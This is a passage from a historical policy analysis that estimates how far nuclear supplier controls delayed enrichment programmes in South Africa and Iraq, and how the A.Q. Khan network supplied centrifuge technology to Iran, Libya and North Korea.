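The process used a lot of electricity because the gas, mostly hydrogen, lost speed and pressure on every pass through a fixed tube, so compressors had to drive it again at each stage. A centrifuge rotor needs little power to keep spinning once it is up to speed. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, calls the South African process so inefficient that nobody else ever considered using it. It was also dangerous, because explosive hydrogen filled the plant. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in the IAEA's 1993 visits. The agency later lost most of the records of those visits, so parts of his account rest on his memory.

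Kelley says South Africa developed this process at home to avoid international controls, but it may not have been wholly South African. A West German team had developed a similar method, the Becker nozzle process, in the 1960s. Members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, often claimed that the Y-Plant depended almost totally on the German method. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb*, a 1993 article in *Foreign Affairs*, mentions German assistance only as an allegation. J. W. de Villiers, the Atomic Energy Corporation's chairman, wrote the article with Roger Jardine of the ANC and the American scholar Mitchell Reiss.

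The Institute for Science and International Security considers the claim exaggerated, but says too little is known about the programme's early history to be sure. South African scientists undoubtedly learned from published German work, but their separating tubes were different from the German ones. Participants credited years of trial and error at home. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Western government experts agreed with them.

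Other foreign help is better documented. South African staff trained in Europe and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. For the Y-Plant, South Africa imported instruments and valves through roundabout routes and bought small quantities of uranium hexafluoride from France without safeguards. The clearest case of a refused import is the compressor seals. The gap around a compressor's rotating shaft is very hard to seal, and South Africa could not get the seals abroad. Its engineers eventually solved the problem themselves.

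The breakdown of August 1979 may also have been partly due to a lack of imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas the plant enriched. Stumpf blames a massive reaction between this gas and the hydrogen. Kelley says the plant worked well on French uranium hexafluoride but broke down soon after it switched to a South African supply, because impurities blocked the tiny holes in the tubes. Both accounts could be right, since an impurity might have set off the reaction. But Kelley does not claim that France had refused to sell more, and South Africa may have preferred to use its own.

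Kelley also argues that the breakdown left South Africa with too little HEU to have caused a suspected nuclear explosion over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979. The uranium for the device loaded that November had left the plant by September, which weakens this argument, though engineers may not yet have turned it into metal.

### The American fuel cut-off

The United States had supplied South Africa's research reactor, Safari-1, and about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium to fuel it. The reactor had been under IAEA safeguards since 1965. The United States stopped supplying the fuel in 1975 or 1976 (accounts differ) and kept South Africa's advance payment for a cancelled shipment until 1981.

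The French-supplied Koeberg power station near Cape Town ran into similar trouble. Eskom, the state electricity company, had a contract for the American government to enrich the station's uranium. After Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, the United States refused to let Eskom send its enriched uranium to France to be made into fuel, but still charged Eskom for the enrichment. The dispute lasted until 1984, when the United States allowed Eskom to sell the material.

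Stumpf argues that the cut-off backfired. He thinks it was probably the point at which isolation pushed South Africa into "full proliferation", and that the United States lost what little leverage it had. This explanation conveniently puts part of the blame on Washington, and the order of events counts against it. The government had decided to build the Y-Plant by 1969 and had approved a nuclear explosive in 1974, before it lost any fuel. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference site, also reverses the cause and effect, stating that South Africa lost access to American material because it was enriching uranium outside safeguards.

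Stumpf would reply that the explosive was officially for peaceful purposes until about 1977. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, and de Villiers agreed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites a 1983 American intelligence report that dates the start of the weapons programme to 1973. If either earlier date is right, the cut-off cannot have caused the decision. The cut-off may have contributed if Stumpf's date is right, but Cuban troops had been building up in Angola since 1975, which was a stronger reason to want a deterrent than a quarrel over fuel.

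The point about leverage has better support. When the Kalahari test site became known in August 1977, the French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel the Koeberg reactors. South Africa abandoned the site that month. Several governments were protesting, so it's unclear how much the French warning mattered. But France could make that threat only because it was still doing nuclear business with South Africa.

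The cut-off did strengthen the case for making reactor fuel at home. South Africa built a second enrichment plant to supply Koeberg, with a capacity of 300,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, compared with about 10,000 at the Y-Plant. The larger plant reached full production only in 1988. In the meantime, China sold South Africa low-enriched uranium without safeguards, and operators blended it with material from the Y-Plant to fuel Koeberg. The larger plant closed in 1995 because it cost too much to run.

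Making reactor fuel took some of the Y-Plant's capacity away from weapons. The plant had to make fuel enriched to 45% for Safari-1, and from June to December 1986 it made low-enriched uranium for trial fuel at Koeberg. The loss was smaller than it looks, because part of the Safari-1 fuel came from partly enriched uranium that had collected on the plant's filters. By 1986 South Africa also had more HEU than its finished weapons needed.

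### From one device to six

In 1979 the government gave the job of making weapons to Armscor, the state arms company, which completed its first device in 1982. Stumpf writes that the others followed at an "orderly pace" of less than one a year, in line with the supply of HEU. By Kelley's account, however, a test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety fault, and South Africa then completed no devices until 1988, while unused HEU piled up.

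Armscor officials gave the Institute for Science and International Security dates that fit Kelley's version better. The first weapon to meet Armscor's own standards was ready in August 1987, and three more followed before the programme ended in 1989. The six completed devices also included one loaded in 1979, which South Africa kept for a demonstration, and Armscor's first model, from 1982. A seventh was unfinished.

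The supply of highly enriched uranium (HEU) did not hold the programme back for most of the 1980s. Export controls probably played little part in the weapon delays either. Armscor imported machine tools and furnaces despite the general sanctions against apartheid, and nuclear controls covered few of them. It made many other items itself to keep the programme secret, which slowed the work.

### How long the controls delayed the first bomb

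In December 1975, American analysts thought South Africa might have a weapon made with highly enriched uranium (HEU) between 1976 and 1978. It had enough HEU for one in mid-1979, one to three years later. Since the forecast already allowed for the controls, the gap mostly reflects how slowly the plant came into operation. The whole cascade began running in March 1977, the first HEU came ten months later, and accumulating 55 kilograms took another nineteen months.

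That last step took eight months longer than it should have, mainly because of faults in the plant. At its estimated average capacity, the Y-Plant could have made about 60 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, so 55 kilograms should have taken eleven months. But enriched uranium stuck to the filters, and some of it mixed back into the less enriched gas. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) also attributes the plant's disappointing output to operating problems. The plant was also small, and even at the expected rate it would have made only about one bomb's worth a year.

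The best benchmark for how long South Africa would have taken without controls is again Union Carbide's estimate, 6.5 to 7 years with outside help if the country belonged in the middle group with Brazil and India. That gives a date of 1975 or 1976 counting from the decision in early 1969, or 1977 or 1978 counting from the start of construction in 1971.

$$1979 - 1978 = 1 \text{ year}, \qquad 1979 - 1975 = 4 \text{ years}$$

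The controls therefore delayed South Africa's programme by an estimated one to four years, with a best guess of two. The best guess is below the middle of the range because the benchmark is a minimum, and because a government that took two years to start building its own plant might not have hurried with an imported one. Confidence in the range is moderate, perhaps 65%. The main doubt is whether South Africa would have bought a centrifuge at all. It hoped to sell enriched uranium, and might have insisted on its own process for that reason. If so, the controls delayed it only by the time spent on seals and similar parts, probably less than a year.

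| Cause of lost time | Approximate loss | Did it delay the first bomb's worth of HEU? | Part played by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a process instead of buying one | One to three years | Yes | Probably the main cause |
| Compressor seals and other refused parts | Less than a year | Yes | Direct |
| Uranium lost on filters and by remixing | About eight months | Yes | Indirect, through the choice of process |
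| Breakdown of 1979–81 | Nearly two years | No | Unclear |
| Trial fuel for Koeberg in 1986 | Up to seven months | No | Indirect, through the fuel cut-off |
| Safety fault in the weapon | Five or six years | No | Little or none |

South Africa took about ten and a half years from the decision to build the plant, close to the twelve years Union Carbide estimated for a middling country without American know-how. But that estimate was for a different technology, and South Africa already had laboratory results by 1969.

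The official figures also probably understate the programme's cost. Stumpf puts the whole weapons programme at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The Foreign Affairs article gives about 750 million rand, less than 0.5% of the defence budget. It also records the ANC's doubts about such figures, since the Atomic Energy Corporation received up to 980 million rand a year at the programme's peak. Some of that money may well have gone to weapons.

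### Why South Africa gave up its weapons

Officials later said that the government had planned to use its bombs mainly to put pressure on the West. Under this plan, if Soviet-backed forces threatened South Africa, the government would first tell Western governments privately that it had nuclear weapons. If they still did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one. But many in the ANC believed that the government would have used them against black Africans.

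Either way, the threat that officials cited soon receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on the withdrawal of Cuban troops, who had numbered about 50,000, and Namibia was moving towards independence from South Africa. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. De Klerk, who became president that September, had begun the reforms that would end apartheid, and by November he had approved dismantling the weapons. The American nuclear security organisation NTI also lists the dissolution of the Soviet Union among the causes, but that happened two years later.

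The Y-Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and technicians began taking the weapons apart in July. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and finished returning the HEU to the Atomic Energy Corporation that September. De Klerk revealed the programme to Parliament only on 24 March 1993, after months of press reports and pressure from the ANC.

The delay did not cause this outcome. It lasted one to four years and was over by 1979, almost a decade before the war in Angola ended. South Africa then had enough HEU for a bomb for ten years before it gave up the programme. Kelley argues that there was an indirect effect, because the plant's breakdown and the safety fault left South Africa without usable weapons when the threat was greatest, and this helped to end the programme. But the government was still fitting out new weapons laboratories when it cancelled the work in 1989,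 which suggests that technical failure had not discouraged it.

A better case for the controls is that they gave South Africa something to gain by disarming. Stumpf writes that for most of the 1980s, officials thought joining the treaty would bring no real benefit in nuclear trade unless apartheid was also reformed. Once de Klerk began the reforms, joining offered clear advantages. Nuclear trade was probably a small advantage compared with better relations with other African countries and an end to the economic isolation caused mainly by sanctions against apartheid.

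South Africa kept the uranium it had removed from its bombs. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted it as fuel for the Safari-1 reactor, where it hoped to make medical isotopes worth 400 to 500 million rand over ten years. The corporation had also been developing centrifuges, which the 1993 visits did not cover. Some South African firms later supplied A. Q. Khan's network.

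## Iraq: several routes pursued at once until the 1991 war

Iraq tried for about a decade to make fissile material and never made enough for a bomb. After Israel destroyed its French-built reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to an old enrichment method that exporters barely controlled. In 1987 it added centrifuges, with illegal help from German engineers. War stopped both efforts in January 1991, so any date for when they would have succeeded is an estimate. Supplier controls probably delayed Iraq by about three years, mostly by steering it towards the older, slower method.

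### Osirak and the turn to uranium

Iraq first tried to buy a reactor fuelled with natural uranium, a type well suited to making plutonium, from Canada and France. Both attempts failed. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) attributes this partly to suppliers tightening their controls after India's 1974 nuclear test. Albright took part in the later inspections of Iraq and interviewed many of the people involved. In 1976 France instead sold Iraq Osirak, a 40-megawatt research reactor. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactor would be under IAEA safeguards.

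Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up. Iraqi scientists had estimated that it could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about 4 kilograms, and Israeli ones about 8. Iraq would therefore have needed one to four years of undetected diversion to reach the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms. It would also have needed a plant to separate the plutonium, but it only ever had a laboratory that recovered about 5 grams.

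The bombing of Osirak is the main rival to export controls as an explanation for Iraq's slow progress, but it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Her International Security policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for experience it could later use with a better reactor outside safeguards. But Albright thinks Iraq meant to make plutonium secretly in Osirak or copy the reactor.

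Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the enrichment programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without Israel's bombing. He had an obvious motive for blaming Israel, but the formal decision to enrich uranium came within months of the attack, which supports his account.

Suppliers kept the plutonium route closed after Osirak was bombed. A willing seller could have replaced the reactor in a few years, but Iraq could not find one. It also approached companies in five countries about building a reactor underground, without success. Iraq designed a reactor of its own but gave up on it in 1988, because it had no heavy water and the enrichment programmes were competing for the same engineers.

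### Enrichment with magnets

In late 1981 Iraq chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) as its main method of making HEU and gaseous diffusion as its second. An EMIS machine electrically charges uranium atoms and sends them in a beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path. Uranium-238 is heavier than uranium-235 and follows a slightly wider curve, so the two land in different collectors. The United States used such machines to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and declassified much of the technology after the Second World War.

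Iraq gave its reasons for choosing electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) in a 1981 evaluation. The open literature described the method well, and the main equipment and software were not on export control lists. The machines were large and had no fast-moving parts, so inexperienced engineers could build them, and a fault in one would not stop the others. Diffusion required many controlled items that Iraq could not make, and Iraq judged centrifuges too difficult. It also recognised that EMIS would take a long time to develop and require a great deal of money and labour.

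Fear of discovery also mattered. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the EMIS team avoided foreign help because the risk of exposure far outweighed the technical benefit, according to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a report to the UN Security Council. Their word is weak evidence, because in the same talks they denied that Iraq's intelligence service had bought equipment until the inspectors showed them documents proving that it had. The programme also had some foreign help, since a Yugoslav firm put up the buildings for the main EMIS plant. But a declassified CIA paper calls the EMIS effort "largely indigenous", so the officials' claim is probably broadly true.

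Progress was slow. The first small machine separated uranium in January 1986, more than four years after the decision, and larger test machines began enriching in spring 1988. The production plant at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was supposed to have 90 machines and make about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq planned to install 24 of the larger machines there by December 1990 but managed only eight. In November 1990, their best month, those eight produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to about 4%, roughly a twentieth of what the design called for.

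By January 1991 the EMIS programme had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, only about 7 grams of it HEU. Those 7 grams are a poor measure of its progress. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official who later left Iraq, told Albright that the team made them to quiet criticism of the delays. The production records fit his account, because all the HEU came from one machine in 1989.

The method need not take so long. The Manhattan Project started building its electromagnetic plant in February 1943 and had enough uranium for a bomb by July 1945, but it had American industry and almost unlimited money behind it. Iraq's machines broke down constantly, which Albright blames on badly made vacuum parts and unreliable ion sources, which produce the beam. So weak industry and poor management caused some of the delay. Controls added to it by pushing Iraq towards a method that required it to make so much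 itself.

Gaseous diffusion did worse, and Iraq cancelled it in 1989 without having built a working plant. The team could not make a porous barrier strong enough for industrial use, and it never got compressors in the large numbers it needed. A small laser-enrichment project also failed. Iraqi officials said export controls and voluntary refusals by several suppliers had kept them from importing critical equipment. Controls worked well against the laser project, but Iraq's nuclear managers had never taken lasers very seriously.

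### German centrifuge experts and the 1990 refusals

In August 1987 the diffusion group, under Mahdi al-Ubeidy, moved to a site at Rashdiya and began work on centrifuges. It now answered to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had good contacts among German arms suppliers. Within months the group built its first centrifuge, using published American work, but that model never spun fast enough with gas inside to enrich uranium noticeably.

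Better centrifuges depended on foreign goods in a way EMIS did not. The rotor had to be made of carbon fibre or maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. Iraq also needed precise machine tools to shape the parts, and advice from people who had built centrifuges. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation (2003)*, a conference paper from the Institute for Science and International Security, counts Iraq among several states that could not make centrifuges unaided and relied on illicit or questionable purchases.

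In spring 1988 Iraq approached H+H Metalform, a German firm that was already supplying Iraq's missile programme. That August two German centrifuge experts, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, travelled to Baghdad with secret drawings. Stemmler also handed over about 70 classified technical reports. From 1989 a third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more reports and some 40 carbon-fibre rotors, and helped to assemble the first modern centrifuge. It was spinning by about April 1990, and in July Ubeidy's group began testing with uranium gas. The group had taken less than three years to reach that point.

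Legal trade also helped Iraq. In 1989 about 20 Iraqis took courses at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge cascades for Urenco. The courses covered subjects with ordinary industrial uses, such as welding and vacuum technology, but the trainees slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the cascade piping. Iraq also obtained 100 tonnes of maraging steel abroad.

Suppliers began to refuse Iraq more often in 1990, with modest results. Interatom cancelled a second round of courses after the West German government grew suspicious. Tighter export controls stopped some of the parts Iraq had ordered for 50 test centrifuges, but enough arrived for its research. Iraq had also ordered a machine from the Swiss firm ALWO for winding carbon-fibre rotors, but trouble getting a German export licence for one Siemens component delayed the machine for months.

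The best-known case of Iraq being denied equipment came in March 1990, when British customs officers at Heathrow seized American-made capacitors bound for Iraq after a joint undercover operation with US customs. Such capacitors can help fire a bomb's detonators. The seizure made the public aware that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, but it did not slow the production of fissile material.

One country's refusal to sell still did little if another country would. Sokolski (1994), in *Proliferation*, recalls that shortly before the Gulf crisis the United States blocked an American company's shipment to Iraq because it would have helped the weapons programme. Several German firms sold Iraq similar products, and their government saw nothing wrong with the sales. Sokolski had worked on such cases at the Pentagon and was arguing against looser controls, but Albright's account of the German suppliers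 is consistent with his.

The UN embargo of August 1990, imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait, was far more effective. It kept Iraq from getting the last machine tools it needed for its centrifuge factory at Al Furat. It also blocked French equipment suitable for making bellows, the flexible joints in longer centrifuges. Iraq tried to bring in the Swiss winding machine through Singapore, but Jordan refused to let it cross the border. The embargo worked because it covered all goods and nearly every country enforced it. Governments accepted such a broad embargo only because Iraq had seized Kuwait, so its success is little evidence of how well ordinary supplier controls can work.

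### The crash programme

In mid-August 1990 Kamel ordered his engineers to build a bomb within six months from highly enriched uranium (HEU) that Iraq already had. France and the Soviet Union had supplied it as fuel for research reactors. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards, and the suppliers relied on inspectors to notice if any went missing. It had originally contained 39.5 kilograms of HEU at an average enrichment of about 84%, or about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

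By mid-January 1991 the engineers had installed and tested equipment to recover the HEU but had not recovered any. They also planned to enrich the Soviet-supplied uranium further in a cascade of about 50 centrifuges. The embargo left them short of parts, and only about 20 of their 50 rotors were good enough. The crash programme also took engineers away from Al Tarmiya, which slowed the installation of machines there.

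Allied bombing began on 17 January 1991 and destroyed most of Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre south of Baghdad where this work was taking place.

### How close Iraq was in January 1991

The published accounts disagree partly because some estimate how soon Iraq could have made a single device from the reactor fuel, while others estimate how soon it could have produced enough HEU of its own. The second milestone is the one for comparing Iraq with Pakistan and South Africa.

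Albright reports that several inspectors thought Iraq could have finished a nuclear device by the end of 1991, and perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining technical problems. The American-led Iraq Survey Group was more sceptical in its 2004 findings, known as the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. An Iraqi scientist told the group that nuclear work at Al Atheer, the main weapons site, was only just starting in January 1991. According to a press account republished by Global Policy Forum, Duelfer found that Iraq had not completed a weapon design and was far more than months away from having a bomb.

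That press account also says that Iraq had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. If this refers to all enriched uranium, it is too low by a factor of at least a million, since Iraq declared more than a kilogram. The inspectors also said that their estimate held only if everything went well, so a date after 1991 is more likely than one before it.

| Account | Distance from a bomb in January 1991 |
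|---|---|
| Inspectors cited by Albright, reactor fuel | About 5 to 11 months, if all technical problems were solved |
| Albright, Iraq's own HEU | About four years |
| Head of Iraq's centrifuge programme | Six or seven years to a plant of 1,000 machines |
| IAEA | Ready to recover HEU from reactor fuel, no date given |
| Duelfer report | No completed design, more than months away |
| Braut-Hegghammer | On the threshold of a weapons capability |

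Albright made the most detailed calculations of when Iraq could have produced its own HEU. He thought Al Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kilograms from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably not until at least a year or two after that. Starting from low-enriched uranium could have brought the earliest date forward to 1992, but Iraq had none outside safeguards. With the centrifuges included, he projected that Iraq would have accumulated about 34 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 1995, more than both the IAEA's threshold and his own lower figure of 15 kilograms for a bomb.

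Iraq's official plan was to have 1,000 centrifuges running in 1994, but the head of the centrifuge programme told Albright that this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. He may have wanted to make the programme look harmless, and he produced no documents to support the later date.

### How long the controls delayed Iraq

The war ended Iraq's programme before it reached the milestone, so the best available date is an estimate of when Iraq would probably have reached it without the war. Based on Albright's figures, that is between 1993 and 1996, most likely 1995.

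The counterfactual date should be counted from late 1981, when Iraq decided to enrich uranium. Iraq probably belonged in Union Carbide's weakest industrial class, alongside Pakistan. The estimate for that class is eight or nine years with outside help, which gives a date of 1989 or 1990.

Iraq's own centrifuge work gives a second benchmark for how fast it could have moved without the controls, because from 1988 the team could buy much of what it wanted despite them. The team started in August 1987 and planned to have a full plant in 1994, about seven years later. If Iraq had been able to start in the same way in late 1981, the plant would have been running around the end of 1988 and would have made enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1990 or 1991. If the programme head's pessimism was partly justified, 1992 is a reasonable upper limit.

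$$1993 - 1992 = 1 \text{ year}, \qquad 1996 - 1989 = 7 \text{ years}$$

The controls therefore delayed Iraq by an estimated one to seven years, with a best guess of three. Confidence in the range is moderate, perhaps 60%, and confidence in the best guess is low.

The difference between the midpoints of the two ranges would give a delay of four years, but mismanagement is a reason for a lower estimate. Braut-Hegghammer describes "gross inefficiencies" in the programme, and Albright gives many examples. Jafar and Ubeidy were rivals, and Ubeidy lost his place in the main programme after boasting to Kamel about a diffusion result he could not deliver. Iraq contracted for a full EMIS plant before its larger test machines had enriched any uranium, and began a second plant soon afterwards. Time lost to such mismanagement does not count towards the delay caused by controls, nor does time lost because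 the war with Iran competed for money until 1988. However, some of the apparent waste was a response to controls. Iraq ordered equipment for its centrifuge factory before it had a working design, which let it buy many key items before exporters realised what it was doing.

Iraq's desire for secrecy also makes the estimate uncertain. If Iraq chose EMIS mainly to avoid detection and another Israeli attack, it might have done so even if centrifuges had been freely on sale, and the delay caused by controls would be close to the low end of the estimate. But the 1981 evaluation cites the lack of export controls as an advantage of EMIS, and Iraq bought centrifuge technology eagerly once it found sellers, so a delay of several years is still more likely than a delay of one year.

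Even a three-year delay could have mattered a great deal. If the counterfactual date is right, Iraq without the controls would have had a roughly even chance of having enough HEU for a bomb by the time the allies attacked in January 1991.

### War, inspection and destruction

Outside powers did not use most of this time, because they did not know how large the programme was. The IAEA recalled in 1992 that the press had speculated about secret Iraqi work before the war, but that there had been no hard information. Its inspectors visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha while EMIS machines ran in other buildings on the same site.

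The war began over Kuwait. Allied aircraft hit Al Tarmiya and its unfinished duplicate at Ash Sharqat but missed Rashdiya, the headquarters of the centrifuge work, so bombing alone would not have ended the programme. In April 1991 the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear weapons programme and accepting inspections without the usual limits.

Iraq hid as much of its programme from inspectors as it could. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists collection of extracts from IAEA reports, describes how inspectors tracked the EMIS equipment to a military camp. Guards kept them out at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when the inspectors photographed it. That September another team found a large store of programme documents, but Iraq still concealed Rashdiya's role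 and the extent of German help until Kamel defected in August 1995.

The inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment. By February 1994 they had removed all the weapon-usable uranium from Iraq. Iraqi engineers still knew how to restart the work, and in 1993 the CIA estimated that Iraq could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. But the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported Duelfer's conclusion that Iraq had abandoned the nuclear effort after the 1991 war and that its ability to rebuild it had steadily decayed.

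### The 1992 dual-use list and stronger inspections

The discoveries in Iraq showed suppliers how much a country could buy for a weapons programme without ordering anything on the trigger list. Germany, whose firms had been the most embarrassed, adopted broader export controls in 1991. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also held its first full meeting in more than a decade that year, and in Warsaw in April 1992 its members agreed on a common list of about 65 dual-use items.

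Parts of the list resemble an inventory of Iraq's purchases. It covers maraging steel, carbon fibre, the machines that shape them into rotors, and the balancing machines that Iraq had used to find faults in its early centrifuges. It also includes EMIS machines, fast-discharge capacitors and inverters of the kind Pakistan had bought in Britain. Sokolski notes that the group modelled its dual-use controls on rules the United States had applied alone during the 1980s.

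Members can approve sales of listed items, but they agreed to require a licence, to refuse one where there is an unacceptable risk that the item will help a weapons programme, and not to undercut each other's refusals. The last rule was aimed at cases like the German sales that Sokolski describes. A list will always miss some goods, so the United States also required a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knew they were meant for a nuclear weapon, as the Office of Technology Assessment recorded in 1994.

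At Warsaw the members also agreed to sell trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons only if all of the buyer's nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards. This would have made a difference in Pakistan and South Africa, but Iraq had already accepted such safeguards and cheated. Detecting cheating like Iraq's required inspectors who could look beyond the sites a government declared.

In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections, including at undeclared sites, and could use intelligence from member states to decide where to look. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more of its nuclear activity, including its manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. But the protocol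 applies only in states that have agreed to it.

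## The A.Q. Khan network: how a second source of supply shortened the wait

The 1992 dual-use list covered many of the goods a centrifuge programme has to buy, but it applied only in countries that had agreed to it. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan had begun selling the technology he had gathered for Pakistan, and his network later had parts made in places where the list did not apply. Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from him. The purchases probably saved North Korea three to five years in building an enrichment plant, but they did not bring forward its first bomb. Iran may have gained almost nothing, because much of what it bought was of poor quality.

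### From buying to selling

Khan first built the network to buy parts for his enrichment plant at Kahuta, and later used it to sell such parts. Much of the public record of those sales comes from Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whom the Malaysian police questioned (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004). Tahir took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. Through Khan he met the European middlemen who were supplying Pakistan with centrifuge parts. Some of them had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands.

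These contacts could serve other buyers too, and Pakistan soon had old machines to sell. By 1995 Khan's laboratory had replaced its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, which had about twice the capacity, according to Braun and Chyba's *Proliferation Rings* (2004). Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to ship two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which they brought in two briefcases.

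Khan reportedly told Pakistani intelligence officers that he wanted to make other Muslim countries more secure, according to NTI's *AQ Khan Revelations*. That motive does not explain the sales to North Korea. Braun and Chyba describe a barter in which North Korea supplied plans for its Nodong missile and received centrifuge technology in return. Pakistan tested its own version of the missile in April 1998. Khan seems unlikely to have arranged such a trade without help from the Pakistani state, although the government blamed him alone.

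Tahir described the network as loose, with no head or deputy. He had an interest in saying so, because President George W. Bush had called him its chief financial officer and money launderer. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) describes a hub and spokes, with Pakistan at the centre. The two descriptions are compatible, since the suppliers could work independently and still depend on Khan for designs and customers.

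### A factory outside the rules

Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Tahir first planned to have some of the parts made in Turkey, then chose Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff that made parts for cars and the oil industry. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner as a consultant. Tinner, whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, equipped the factory with machine tools made in Britain, France and Taiwan.

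The factory made 14 types of aluminium component. SCOPE bought about 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the police said the metal was not a controlled item. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) also puts the network's purchases at hundreds of tonnes, including some for work in Switzerland. Employees told the police that Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished and erased the files from the company's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets.

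The police concluded that SCOPE's managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. This is plausible, although the police had a reason to be lenient because the prime minister's son controlled the factory (Los Angeles Times, 2004). SCOPE made none of the centrifuge's vital rotating parts, and Malaysian nuclear experts could not tell from photographs what its components were for. Its contract covered at most about 15% of the components the network wanted for Libya, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

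Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, also reports that Turkish workshops made the motors and the frequency converters, which are similar to the inverters Pakistan bought in Britain in the 1970s. The workshops imported some components from Europe, assembled the equipment and sent it to Dubai under false end-user certificates. An end-user certificate is meant to identify the user of the goods for the exporter's government.

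Shipping through Dubai hid the link between the factories and the customer. SCOPE sent four shipments there between December 2002 and August 2003, and the police found no document showing that it had exported anything to Libya. One packing list named a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods sent to a different firm. It is unclear who owned Gulf Technical Industries. The police linked it to a British businessman and his son, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* names Tahir as the controlling shareholder.

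Malaysia had no law controlling such components and had not signed the Additional Protocol. The police pointed out that most of the middlemen came from European countries that had done both, but those countries' controls did not reach a factory in Malaysia. Braun and Chyba note that nothing prevented a European engineer from advising such a factory if he disguised the purpose of the work well enough. Hobbs and Young (*Calling All Actors*, 2015) add that buyers look for goods that fall just short of the listed specifications, and that Nuclear Suppliers Group members apply the common lists with very different levels of rigour.

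In the 1970s Pakistan's agents had to get each order past the seller's government. By 2002 the network could avoid much of that scrutiny by buying raw metal and machine tools and moving the manufacturing to a country without controls.

### What the network could not ship

| | Iran | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | From about 1987 | P-1 and P-2 designs | Designs and assembly instructions |
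| Complete machines | Used machines, 1994–95 | A small number | 20 P-1s and two P-2s |
| Parts | About 2,000, not all from Khan | A list of what to buy | Most parts for 200 P-1s, and some of the P-2 order |
| Weapon design | Suspected, not proven | Suspected, not proven | Sold |
| Training | In using some equipment | Not known | Several programmes, including machine-tool courses in Spain |

The network offered Libya almost everything needed for a complete enrichment plant, and Braun and Chyba estimate that the sales earned it about $100 million. They say that the network's weapon design probably came from China, which had given it to Pakistan in the 1980s, and that Khan reportedly offered a design to Iraq in 1990.

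None of the three customers could buy the experience of making centrifuges and keeping a cascade running. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* cites a distinction that the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi draw between explicit knowledge, which can be written down and copied, and tacit knowledge, which has not been put into words and perhaps can't be. People usually learn tacit knowledge by doing the work or from someone who has done it. A drawing gives a part's dimensions, for example, but may not show why the designer chose them or which ones an engineer can safely change.

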